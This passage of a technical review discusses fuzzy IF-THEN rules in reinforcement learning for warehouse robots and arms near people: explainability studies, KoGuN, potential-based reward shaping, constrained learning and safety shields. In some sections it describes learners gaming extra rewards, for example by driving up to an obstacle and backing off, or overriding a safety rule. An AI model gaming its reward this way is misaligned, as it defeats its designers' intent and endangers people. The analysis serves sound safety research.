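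Designers can keep the number of rules down by leaving conditions out. The rule "if the nearest obstacle ahead is near, the speed scale is 0" uses one input and covers every combination of the other 16, which would otherwise take 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, separate rules. But such short rules overlap in ways that are hard to see, and the program averages their outputs, as it did with "if the obstacle is near, stop" and "if the robot is slow, keep the commanded speed". A reviewer also can't find a missing combination by looking for an empty cell in a table, because each rule leaves out most of the inputs.

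Designers can also arrange small rule bases in a hierarchy. The first combines two inputs into an intermediate value, the next combines that value with a third input, and so on. For 17 inputs, this takes 16 rule bases of 9 rules each, or 144 rules in total. An intermediate value such as "danger on the left" is easy to understand, but others may mean nothing to a reader, such as a mixture of turning speed, zone radius and the distance in sector seven. In a long chain, a reader also has to trace one decision through up to 16 rule bases, and the chain can't represent every way in which inputs far apart in it might interact.

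Grouping related inputs is usually better, as in the earlier design that applies one short rule base to each sector of the robot's view. An engineer then only has to read four rules, and the explanation of a decision consists of the sector with the lowest speed scale and the rules that fired there. But this robot can't respond to combinations of sectors. For example, it can't recognise that a person on its left and a shelf on its right leave a gap too narrow to drive through.

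### Do people understand the robot better?

A rule list that looks clear to its author may still confuse others, so researchers need to test explanations on people, but they don't agree on what to measure. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found no consensus on how to define explainability. It cites one definition based on how well people understand a decision and another based on how consistently people can predict a model's output.

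*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a study in which 15 participants worked with three models that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a list of decision rules and a small neural network. Given a set of inputs, participants worked out what each model would do, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. The researchers expected the tree and the list to be more interpretable and quicker to use than the neural network.

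This directly tests whether people can carry out a model's calculation by hand. But even a large advantage for the tree would not show that people could predict a moving robot's behavior at a glance, or notice that one of its rules was dangerous. The network was also unusually simple, because the researchers had removed the non-linear functions between its layers. A normal deep Q-network would have been far harder to work through, and perhaps impossible in a questionnaire.

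A larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), tested reward decomposition with 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken a course on AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at 14 points, predicted which of four objects it would attack. After each prediction, one group saw bars for the separate parts of the agent's Q-values, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the output. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions.

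People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Going by the published statistics, this difference accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores among people in these two groups. Across all participants, seeing the reward bars accounts for about 5% of the variation, which is statistically significant, and seeing the saliency maps for about 2%, which is not.

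The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent. It expected large penalties for damage to its own side even when it attacked enemies, because its training method estimated the value of behaviour that still included random actions, some of which hit friendly units. Eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars. That is only about one in eight of the people who saw them, so a company that relied on the bars to catch such faults would need several reviewers.

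Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At several of the 14 points, the agent's choice was counter-intuitive and every group did worse than random guessing. At three points, the people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. One participant without explanations correctly predicted an attack by assuming the agent would choose the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

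Iucci did not test either method on users, so the thesis's claim that they build trust is only an expectation. Anderson and colleagues' results suggest measuring trust and understanding separately for different situations, because an explanation that helps with one decision may hinder another. Their participants had eight minutes for most decisions. An engineer investigating an incident might have that long, but a person who meets the robot in an aisle has a second or two, and needs a robot whose next move is easy to predict without explanation.

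## How can rules guide a reinforcement learner's exploration?

A reinforcement learner without prior knowledge begins by acting at random. The rebuilt warehouse learner chooses among 12 speed scales, so early in training it stops for a person in only about one decision out of twelve. To wait for five decisions while somebody walks past, it has to pick a scale of 0 five times in a row, which happens by chance about once in 250,000 attempts. Until then, it can't learn that waiting brings more reward, and it keeps driving into people. That is harmless in a simulator, but it means the robot can't be trained this way in a real aisle.

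An engineer already knows that the robot should slow down near people and could give it this rule from the start. The rule can influence which actions the learner chooses, the reward it receives, or its estimate of how good an action is. In each case it only guides the learner, which can still break the rule, whereas a hard limit would block the forbidden action.

### Following a rule most of the time

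In the simplest method, if a human rule covers the current situation, the learner follows it with a large probability. Otherwise, it explores as usual, acting at random with probability ε. *Improving Efficiency of Training a Virtual Treatment Planner Network* (2020) describes this method for radiotherapy, where a network learns to adjust the settings of a planning program.

Suppose the warehouse robot follows the rule "if the nearest obstacle is near, stop" 90% of the time, and ε is 0.2. Near an obstacle, random exploration would then try a speed scale of 0.4 about once in 600 decisions, instead of about once in 60 without the rule. If the rule is right, the robot has far fewer collisions while it learns, but if a scale of 0.4 would have been better, it needs about ten times as long to find out. It can still find out because Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy from whatever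 actions the robot takes, as long as it keeps trying all of them, which it wouldn't do if it followed the rule every time.

After training, the engineer can switch the rule off. The robot then runs on an ordinary Q-network, which is no easier to read than one trained without the rule.

*Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates rules that speed up learning from rules that prevent disasters. In the game Flappy Bird, the learner improved faster with a rule against flying too high or too low between two pipes. In a grid world, a safety rule kept the learner away from catastrophic moves, and the learner performed much better early in training.

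Rules can also guide exploration without any knowledge of the task. *A new soft computing method for integration of experts' knowledge* (Annabestani, Abedi and colleagues, 2021) uses a fuzzy system to turn each action's estimated value into a probability of choosing it. The paper compares this system with **softmax**, a standard formula that makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the action's score. On a simulated choice between ten slot machines, the fuzzy version settled after about 20% of the run and softmax after about 50%, but the average share of best choices was only slightly higher, at 70.5% against 68.3%. Such a rule wouldn't protect people from the warehouse robot, because an untried action has no bad estimate yet. The rule would make the action less likely only after the robot had hit somebody.

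### KoGuN: rules whose influence fades

KoGuN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds its fuzzy rules into the policy itself. Each rule recommends one action, such as "if the obstacle is near and the robot is fast, then stop". Its strength is

strength = c₀ × min(c₁μ₁, c₂μ₂, …)

where μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the degrees to which the conditions hold, and the c's are weights that training can change. They all start at 1, so at first the rule works exactly as its author wrote it. The strengths give a list of preferences p, with one number per action.

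A neural network then takes these preferences and the state and produces its own list, p′. The program mixes the two lists and draws an action at random from

softmax((w₁p + w₂p′) / τ)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the program favours the higher score, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1. They lowered w₁ linearly from 0.7 to 0.1 during training, so the rules dominate at the start and the network at the end.

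For example, suppose the rules give "stop" a preference of 0.8 and "go" 0.1, while the network gives them 0.3 and 0.7:

| Weight of the rules, w₁ | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 97.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 5% |

Under Zhang and colleagues' schedule, the network would start to outweigh the rule a little after halfway through training. Before that, the rule prevents most of the collisions that random exploration would cause, but not all. At w₁ = 0.7, the robot in the example still drives on in 2.4% of its decisions, or about once every four seconds if it makes ten decisions a second.

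The rules help only in situations they cover. In other situations, both preferences in p are 0, so the action comes from an untrained network and is effectively random.

Zhang and colleagues tested KoGuN on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, two versions of a moon landing, and Flappy Bird. They compared it with PPO, the training algorithm it builds on, over five runs per task. KoGuN learned each task in far fewer updates than PPO, although its rules performed poorly on their own. The paper shows the speed-up in learning curves but gives no number for it.

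Of the six rules for the pole, four push the cart towards the side to which the pole is falling, and the other two are meant to keep the cart on its track. For instance, if the pole is nearly upright and the cart is too far left and moving left, the fifth rule pushes the cart right. But that push makes the pole tip to the left, and the third rule then pushes the cart left again. This conflict may be one reason the rules did badly without the network.

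The advantage was greatest when rewards were rare. In one experiment, the program saved up the rewards for balancing the pole and gave them out only every 50, 100 or 250 steps. An untrained learner that drops the pole after 30 steps has little chance of getting any reward to learn from. PPO alone could hardly learn at the longer delays, while KoGuN's rules kept the pole up long enough for rewards to arrive. A warehouse robot that gets a reward only at the end of its route has a similar problem.

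Letting training adjust the rules' weights worked better than fixing them, at least for the pole, and the rules themselves became better controllers during training. Zhang and colleagues also tried two kinds of refining network. The better one overall was a pair of networks. The first reads the state and sets the weights of the second, which turns p into p′. Early in training, the program protects the rules by not passing them corrections from the still untrained refining network.

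None of the four tasks concerns robot safety. A crash ends the game, and the learner starts again.

### What is left of KoGuN's rules

After training, an engineer can still read the rules and their weights. Qing and colleagues regard these weights as showing how each piece of human knowledge influences the agent's decisions, and describe the network's changes to the output as slight. But the formula doesn't limit the size of these changes. At w₁ = 0.1, the network supplies nine tenths of the mixture. In the example, the robot drives on 95% of the time even though the rules clearly favour stopping. The network might also have learned to agree with the rules almost everywhere, but to check this, an engineer would have to count how often the robot takes the action with the highest rule preference.

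Like tuned membership functions, these weights can change what a rule means without changing its wording. Suppose "near" holds to degree 0.8 and "fast" to degree 0.9, so the stop rule has a strength of 0.8. If training halves the weight of either the whole rule or "near" alone, the strength falls to 0.4. But in the second case, even an obstacle touching the robot counts as near to degree 0.5 at most.

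A bad rule need not do lasting damage, because its influence fades. If a rule tells the robot to speed up near shelves, the robot will mostly do so early on, hit some shelves and lose reward, and the network can then learn to override the rule. But the training process cannot distinguish a wrong rule from a correct one that does not seem to increase reward. If the simulated people always step aside, slowing down for them takes time and never prevents a collision. The learner would then override the most important safety rule, and would do so more thoroughly the longer it trained.

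### Putting a danger rule into the reward

A designer can also turn a rule into extra reward, for example by giving the robot five points whenever it moves away from an obstacle. But the learner can then collect points by driving up to the obstacle and backing off again, over and over. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures in adding rewards to the form of the added reward, and showed which form is safe to add:

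F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the **potential**, is a number that the designer assigns to each state according to how promising it is. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the program adds F to the ordinary reward. This technique is called potential-based reward shaping.

Take the rule "if the obstacle is near, the situation is dangerous" and set Φ to −10 times the degree of "near", which falls from 1 at 0.3 m to 0 at 0.6 m. The potential is −2 at 0.54 m and −7 at 0.39 m. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, driving from the first distance to the second earns

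0.99 × (−7) − (−2) = −4.93

and backing off again earns 0.99 × (−2) + 7 = 5.02. The robot therefore gets a warning as soon as it approaches, instead of having to trace a collision back to decisions it made several steps earlier. This is why a good potential speeds up learning. The round trip earns almost nothing, because the discounted total is only 0.04.

The same cancellation explains why the best policy doesn't change. Over a whole run of T steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

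F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's total reward from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

This guarantee means that a wrong danger rule can't make a bad policy the best one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. For the same reason, a correct danger rule can't fix a bad reward. In the patent application's example, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for half a metre of travel. If hitting people is part of the best policy under that reward, it still will be after the designer adds the danger rule in this form. A designer who wants the final robot to be more careful has to change the original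 reward.

The guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, which a learner may never reach. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, because it can steer exploration away from useful states. If someone set the limit for "near" at 6 m instead of 0.6 m, the robot would receive a warning in almost every aisle and could spend most of its training in the few open spaces.

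### Why a good danger rule can still teach badly

The potential has to be 0 whenever an episode ends, and a collision usually ends the episode. With the negative potential in the example, a robot that crashes from 0.33 m away, where "near" holds to degree 0.9, receives 0 − (−9) = +9 points from the danger rule. These points only return what the robot lost as it approached, so the total is still correct. But if the penalty for a collision is 10 points, the net reward at impact is −1, and early in training the learner may value the crash above many harmless actions. With Iucci's penalty of 5,000 points, the 9 returned points would be negligible.

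The designer could use a positive potential instead, such as 10 times the degree of "far". The robot then loses an extra 1 point for the crash, but it loses an extra 10 for arriving safely at a goal in open space, so the reward for arriving must be larger than that. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that such a constant shift can make the extra rewards more useful during an episode but misleading at its end. They also note that shaping can't create the incentive to end in the goal rather than somewhere else, so the original reward must provide it.

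Another error occurs when the robot moves very little or not at all. With the negative potential, a robot standing still at 0.39 m receives 0.99 × (−7) + 7 = +0.07 points at every step, and a robot approaching by less than about 2 mm per step also gains points. At ten decisions a second, the danger rule would slightly reward the robot for moving towards a person at up to about 2 cm/s. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential has some error of this kind.

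Even a perfect potential can fail if the learner's initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner in a 25 by 25 grid the true value of every square as its potential, so each best move earned exactly 0 and every other move earned less. Starting the Q-values at 0.01 worked well, but the learner did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. At −1, the first mediocre move it tried looked better than all the untried ones, so it kept repeating that move. At 1, every untried move looked attractive, so it had to try them all.

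Wiewiora explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The rule is therefore a first guess about the value of each state, and it helps only if it fits the learner's other starting values. A designer can set those values directly in a table, but this is hard in a deep network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead.

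The benefits may be modest on a complicated robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginally faster learning on a humanoid, but changing the scale of the potential-based terms affected training much less than changing the scale of ordinary extra rewards. A designer is therefore less likely to ruin the training by setting the danger rule to 10 points when 20 would have been better.

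A potential of this kind rates states, but many safety rules recommend actions. That makes "if the obstacle is near, slow down" harder to express as a potential than "the obstacle is near". According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a method from 2015 converts any reward into potential form, but researchers showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. Those researchers proposed shrinking the extra reward during training until it has no effect, much as KoGuN shrinks the weight of its rules.

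The finished robot does not contain the danger rule. An engineer can read the rule to see what the designers treated as dangerous during training, but has to test the network to learn whether it avoids those situations.

### Fuzzy rules that do change the goal

Extra rewards without the potential form can also help, but they lack its guarantee. Şahin, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzy Logic Theory-based Adaptive Reward Shaping for Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARS)*, trained simulated racing drones to fly through a zigzag of gates. Their fuzzy rules reward a drone for flying fast when it is far from the next gate and slowly when it is close. Of two drones flying at the same speed, the one closer to the gate gets more reward, to discourage slowing down too early.

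These rules replaced a potential-based term for the distance to the gate. Şahin and colleagues trained each version with five random seeds on three courses and tested each trained policy 5,000 times. On the hardest course, where a drone 32.5 cm wide had to pass through 45 cm openings, training stabilized after about 100 rounds with fuzzy rewards and about 150 without them. Success rates rose by up to about 5%, and results varied less between seeds. On the two easier courses the fuzzy rules did not clearly help, and on the medium one the version without them did slightly better.

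The old distance term ignored speed, so some of the improvement may come simply from taking speed into account. Testing a crisp rule with the same content, such as "within 1 m of the gate, reward speeds below 1 m/s", would have shown how much the fuzzy curves contributed. As printed, the formula for the old term rewards the drone for moving away from the gate, but a minus sign is probably missing, since the drones passed most of the gates.

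Because these rules aren't in potential form, they can permanently change which policy is best. A drone that hovers in front of a gate collects the reward for being close and slow at every step, and flies on only because passing gates brings more reward. If a similar rule rewarded the warehouse robot for slowing down near people, the trained robot could be more careful than the original reward would have made it, which may be what the designer wants. But it could also learn to follow people around slowly. More training won't correct a wrong rule of this kind, because the rule is part of the reward the robot learns to maximize.

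### A critic made of fuzzy rules

Many learners for continuous actions combine an **actor**, which chooses an action, with a **critic**, which estimates that action's Q-value. Training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly, so if the critic overrates a dangerous action, the actor learns to take it.

When a learner begins by imitating a guide, such as a rule base or a human driver, its critic learns mostly from good actions. A neural critic may then assign high values to untried actions, because each update changes weights that it uses for all states and actions. Once the imitation ends, the actor starts to favor the untried actions.

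Qin and Zhao (2026) address this in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* with a critic made of 600 Takagi-Sugeno rules. Each rule uses bell-shaped curves to describe a region of states and actions, and holds one number, y, that estimates the Q-value there. The critic averages these numbers the same way the example rule base averages its speed scales.

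The averaging limits how far an update spreads. If one rule has 90% of the weight in a situation and another has 1%, training changes the first rule's number 90 times as much as the second's. What the robot learns in a corridor therefore hardly affects its estimates for open spaces. All the numbers start low, so an action the robot has never tried should look unattractive.

This protection has a gap, because here too a rule that barely fires can set the output if no other rule fires. If the only rule near an untried action has already learned a high value, the critic gives that action the high value too. The low starting numbers help only if the untrained rules are spread through the regions the robot hasn't visited.

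The imitation has two stages. During the first 20% of episodes, a heavy penalty keeps the actor's actions close to the guide's. The penalty's weight then drops to 0.01, and the robot learns mainly from its own experience. Qin and Zhao give the initial weight as 10 in the text but 1 in the final formula.

One experiment compared the fuzzy critic with a neural one on the simplest navigation task, where the imitation weakened at episode 60. With the neural critic, the success rate began to fall about 40 episodes later, and training eventually collapsed. With the fuzzy critic, the success rate kept rising after episode 60. However, the neural critic was an ordinary one, and one that had learned to give low values to untried actions would have been a stronger baseline.

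The full method was also much better at remembering earlier tasks. A simulated robot learned four increasingly cluttered layouts one after another, and Qin and Zhao then tested it on all of them, averaging over five random seeds:

| Method | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 | Layout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Zhao | 100% | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| KGDDPG, without protection against forgetting | 75% | 43% | 42% | 80% |
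| KGEWC, which protects important weights | 55% | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| KGSI, which does so in another way | 72% | 56% | 71% | 79% |

The table doesn't show how much of this is due to the fuzzy critic, because the method also protects important weights and replays successful journeys from earlier layouts. These percentages also don't measure safety alone, because a journey can fail through a collision or by taking too long. Either failure lowers the reward by 2,000 points.

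On the second layout, the robot's final success rate was 83% to 88% when the imitation penalty faded gradually, compared with 94% when it dropped at once. Qin and Zhao attribute the lower rates to the robot depending on its guide for too long, though they expect that tuning could make the methods about equal.

### When the guide is wrong, and what stays readable

In a narrow corridor, a robot without a guide failed to learn the task. Robots that imitated the guide throughout training succeeded about as often as robots that stopped early, but the two groups learned different priorities. Those that kept imitating retained a strong preference for safety and gave little weight to avoiding unnecessary turns, which Qin and Zhao attribute to a bias in the guide. Those that stopped early learned to favour efficient movement, which Qin and Zhao consider more suitable for a corridor. A safety engineer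 might prefer the robots that kept imitating, especially if people use the corridor.

A robot that never stops imitating a bad guide can keep some of the guide's mistakes permanently. If it stops early, it can unlearn those mistakes, but it can also unlearn the caution it picked up from the guide.

The critic's 600 rules are readable only in principle. The robot's laser scanner supplies 90 distances, so unless the program compresses them first, each rule has more than 90 conditions and the critic has more than 54,000 in total. The rules give the number of points an action is worth. Nobody wrote them as safety requirements, and the critic doesn't control the robot after training.

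Qin and Zhao base their explanations on another part of the system, between the sensors and the actor, where the network produces two numbers that express how far the robot currently favours safety or efficiency. A small set of fixed fuzzy rules turns these numbers into weights for five parts of the reward, including speed, turning and closeness to obstacles. In one recorded journey, the numbers were 0.46 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency at the start, and 0.76 and 0.24 near the goal, where obstacles were close by.

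An engineer can follow this more easily than a Q-value. But the learner could have reduced its penalties by choosing different preferences instead of driving better. Qin and Zhao prevent this by training the two numbers only on a separate task reward, whose weights the robot can't influence. A high safety number still doesn't guarantee that the robot slows down, because the actor is a neural network that receives this number as one of several inputs. An engineer can learn even less about the finished robot from the five reward weights, since they affect only its training.

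On a real robot, the policy reached five targets in an open space and completed its runs in a cluttered one. None of these tests involved people.

### Fuz-RL: fuzzy weights without fuzzy rules

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes value estimates more cautious when sensors, motors or the robot's own weight may differ from what the learner expects. It uses no IF-THEN rules, although its name suggests another rule base.

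The program makes several copies of a state, disturbed slightly to strongly, and estimates the value of each. It then combines these estimates with a **fuzzy measure**, which assigns a weight to every group of disturbance levels. Unlike with probabilities, the weight of a group doesn't have to equal the sum of the weights of its levels.

Suppose a state is worth 100 points under a mild disturbance and 40 under a strong one. Each level has a weight of 0.3 on its own, and the two together have a weight of 1. The combined value, called a **Choquet integral**, starts from the worst case and adds the improvement, multiplied by the weight of the levels that achieve it:

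40 + 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 58

An ordinary average would be 70. This estimate is more cautious because the 0.4 that belongs to neither level alone counts towards the worse outcome. Wan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, optimising such values is equivalent to preparing for the worst case within a set of possible disturbances.

A neural network computes the weights for each state, but the paper is unclear about the network's last step. The main text describes it as a softmax, which makes the individual weights add up to 1. By the paper's equation, the measure then becomes an ordinary set of probabilities and the Choquet integral becomes an ordinary weighted average, with no extra caution. A proof in the appendix mentions a sigmoid instead, which wouldn't force the weights to add up to 1. Anyone reusing the method would need to check which function the code uses.

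Wan and colleagues added the method to three existing safe-learning algorithms and tested them on a pole-balancing cart and a simulated drone, each with two tasks and three kinds of disturbance. They claim better safety in 94.9% of cases and better performance in 88.9%. Of the 36 comparisons in their main table, the share of safety violations was lower in 29, equal in 5 and higher in 2, and the reward was higher in 31. They therefore seem to count ties as safety improvements, but both safety and reward did improve in most comparisons.

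The choice of base algorithm often mattered more than adding Fuz-RL. When the drone had to follow a path with noisy sensors, Fuz-RL cut CPPO's violation rate from 77% to 47%, but another algorithm, CUP, had a rate of 4% with or without Fuz-RL. Compared with RAMU, an existing method for cautious learning, Fuz-RL earned more reward in 83.3% of the comparisons but had fewer violations in only 52.8%.

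The finished Fuz-RL system has no readable safety rule. An engineer could learn from its weights which strength of disturbance counts most in a given state, but not why the robot stopped. The system also has no human-written rule that could be wrong, although its designers' assumptions about disturbances can be wrong. Training prepares Fuz-RL's estimates for random errors in the measured state. A learner that has practised only with such errors may be no better prepared for a person who steps out from behind a shelf, because that isn't a small measurement error.

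## How can rules limit what a reinforcement learner does?

A rule that only guides exploration may stop influencing the learner once training ends. A designer can make the rule's effect last by penalizing the learner for breaking it, or by checking every action and blocking those that would break it. Penalties make violations rarer, while blocking can prevent them entirely if certain assumptions about the robot and the person hold.

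### Rules with a price

In constrained reinforcement learning, the program counts rule-breaking separately from reward. For example, the robot might incur a cost of 1 whenever it is closer to a person than the protective separation distance. The learner then has to solve

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γ_Cᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, γ_C is the discount factor for costs, E stands for the average over many runs, and d is a limit that the designer sets. The Lagrangian method, a common way of solving this, combines the two totals:

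E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ(E[Σ γ_Cᵗcₜ] − d)

During training, the program raises the weight λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d. The designer therefore chooses how much rule-breaking to accept, and training finds the penalty that keeps it to that level. With an ordinary reward, the designer has to guess the penalty in advance.

But the limit applies only to an average. If each collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01 per route, a fleet that drives 1,000 routes a day can average ten collisions a day and still satisfy the constraint. Setting d to 0 doesn't prevent collisions during training, because the learner finds out which actions cause collisions by trying them. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) note in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most implementations use a limit above zero and that this approach doesn't prove safety.

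The advantage of these methods is that the designer needs no model of how the robot or the person moves. But in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) see the most potential for them where unsafe actions do no major damage, which excludes a robot that could injure someone.

### Rules that block actions

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of enforcing a rule at every step, which the robot from the separation-distance example can illustrate. It may drive at no more than 0.5 m/s when a person is 0.81 m away. Suppose its network chooses among speeds of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 m/s with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. The program would have to block the two highest speeds.

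| Method | What the program does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | removes forbidden actions before the network chooses | 0.4 m/s with a probability of 75%, otherwise a stop |
| Projection | changes a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one | 0.8 m/s becomes 0.4 m/s |
| Replacement | substitutes a prepared safe action or a random permitted one | 0.8 m/s becomes a stop, or a random choice between 0 and 0.4 m/s |

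A shield is a check that enforces a rule. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a function that gives the set of permitted actions in each state. If the policy's choice is in the set, the robot must carry it out unchanged.

The check has to cover more than the next step. If a robot is moving at 1 m/s and a person is walking towards it from 0.5 m away, even full braking can't prevent a collision. So Krasowski and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and allows at least one further safe action. A robot that starts in such a state can then stay safe indefinitely.

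They compared the three methods on a simulated drone, using five training algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three methods prevented every violation, while learners without them still broke the rules after training had converged. Replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection. A learner that performs its task well may still need such a check. In a grid world in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded learner earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training.

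### How a shield keeps a way to stop

For robots near people, Thumm and colleagues use a shield that repeats these steps many times during each action of the network:

1. A planner turns the network's action into an intended path.
2. The shield takes the next short step of this path and adds a full braking manoeuvre to it.
3. It calculates all the space that the robot could occupy during the step and the braking, and all the space that any part of the person's body could reach in the same time.
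4. If the two regions never overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield verified one step earlier.

The robot therefore always has a verified way to stop. The proof assumes that the robot starts at a standstill and follows its planned path within a known error. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the sensors locate the person within a known error and delay, and that no part of the person's body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s.

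If a person runs at 3 m/s towards a robot that needs 0.4 s to react and stop, they cover 1.2 m, but the shield allows for only 0.64 m. If the sensors miss the person, the shield finds no overlap and lets the robot keep driving. The proof also treats a stopped robot as safe, so it doesn't cover a person who walks into one.

Some shields learn how the robot's surroundings behave instead of assuming known limits. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees only that the robot will meet its safety requirement with at least a chosen probability, and this guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

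The 2024 framework, called SARA shield, also lets the robot touch people if it does so gently. It accepts a movement if one of three conditions holds for each part of the robot and the body:

- no contact is possible
- contact is possible but the person could not be trapped, and the robot's kinetic energy is below the injury limit for free contacts
- the person could be trapped, and the energy is below a stricter limit for clamping

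In experiments, SARA shield kept contact energy below the injury limits and let the robot work faster than earlier methods did. It needs the extra assumption that people don't actively move into harmful contact.

*ContactRL* (2025) uses projection for a similar purpose. It limits the kinetic energy of the robot's hand, E = ½mv², to keep the contact force below 50 N. But the force also depends on what the robot hits. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is √(2Ek), so a contact four times as stiff doubles the force at the same energy. The force guarantee therefore also needs an upper limit on stiffness.

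### Three experiments with robots near people

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target while a simulated person repeated recorded human movements. The shield prevented all collisions with the person, but the arm often had to brake in the middle of an action. The shield verified only the next short step, so an action could pass at first and fail moments later.

They added a second check that runs before the arm starts to move and verifies both the whole action and the braking after it. If the action fails, one version of the method tries random alternatives until one passes, and another looks for a nearby target that the arm can reach safely. Both cut the number of emergency stops to about a tenth. The random version did the task as well as before, and the other did slightly worse. On a real arm, the original shielded learner completed the task consistently,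 and the additional check made its movements smoother.

Replacing an action is also an intervention, so the network may still have proposed unsafe actions as often as before. The researchers also tried to teach the network to avoid emergency stops by treating each one as a cost in a constrained problem. Even after extensive tuning, this learner could not both do the task well and reduce the stops.

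The thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* applies a weaker kind of shield to a Turtlebot in a simulated warehouse. A cautious backup policy takes over when the robot enters an unsafe state. The shielded learner had 25% fewer collisions during training than the unshielded one and completed its task more easily. The remaining collisions probably happened because the backup takes over only in an unsafe state, which can be too late to stop the robot.

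After training, however, the learner that had trained without a shield was safer. The shielded learner had probably learned less about avoiding people because it had collided less often, just as the early Ericsson learner had too few close encounters to learn from. Switching the shield on after training made both robots more efficient, perhaps because the backup policy got them out of situations that their own policies handled badly.

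The safety envelope around the Hitachi project's robot arm is a broader safety architecture. It made the arm safer but sometimes stopped it needlessly. According to Kreutz and colleagues, the method behind the envelope starts from the risk factors of AI control and derives a protective measure for each.

Fraunhofer IKS calls the productivity lost to needless stops acceptable. Readers can't judge that claim, because the project description doesn't give the share of scenarios that ended safely or the share in which the arm completed its task. Even if all 10,000 simulated scenarios had ended safely, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. A robot that met people 100 times a day could then fail about once a month.

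### Keeping the rule and learning around it

A designer can also let the slow-down rule control the robot's speed and have a learner choose only which task comes next. If the learner chooses tasks that keep the robot away from the person, the rule seldom slows it. The work takes longer when the learner chooses badly, but the rule still protects the person.

*Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* tested this with a real arm that placed small items in four boxes while a person packed and refilled nearby. The arm's speed dropped in steps as the person came closer than 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m. A neural network, trained on about 90 minutes of work, predicted the average speed scale over the next 14 seconds for each box. This network learned from recorded examples, not by reinforcement. Each method ran for about 25 minutes:

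| How the robot chose the next box | Seconds per task | Average speed scale |
|---|---|---|
| In a fixed order | 26.8 | 0.55 |
| At random | 24.7 | 0.60 |
| Farthest from the person's current position | 24.5 | 0.60 |
| Highest predicted speed scale | 18.6 | 0.74 |

The network cut the time per task by about a quarter compared with random choice. The readable rule in the third row hardly helped, because the person often moved elsewhere during the task. But the network also received the person's destination as input, since the operator pressed a button before each new operation. The study didn't test the rule "choose the box farthest from where the person is going", which might have achieved much of the same improvement without a network.

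In a separate simulation, the researchers trained the network with safety distances that were 20% too large. Tasks then took 19.3 seconds instead of 17.7, but the real safety rule remained in force. A network that set the robot's speed could have injured someone if it had learned the wrong distances.

Marzi had a deep reinforcement learner choose a robot's tasks in a simulated packing station. A fixed rule stopped the robot when a person was within 0.5 m and slowed it within 1.5 m. An action mask removed tasks that were impossible at that moment, such as those that needed a different gripper. The reinforcement learner came to avoid the person by waiting until they had left or by working on the opposite side of the table.

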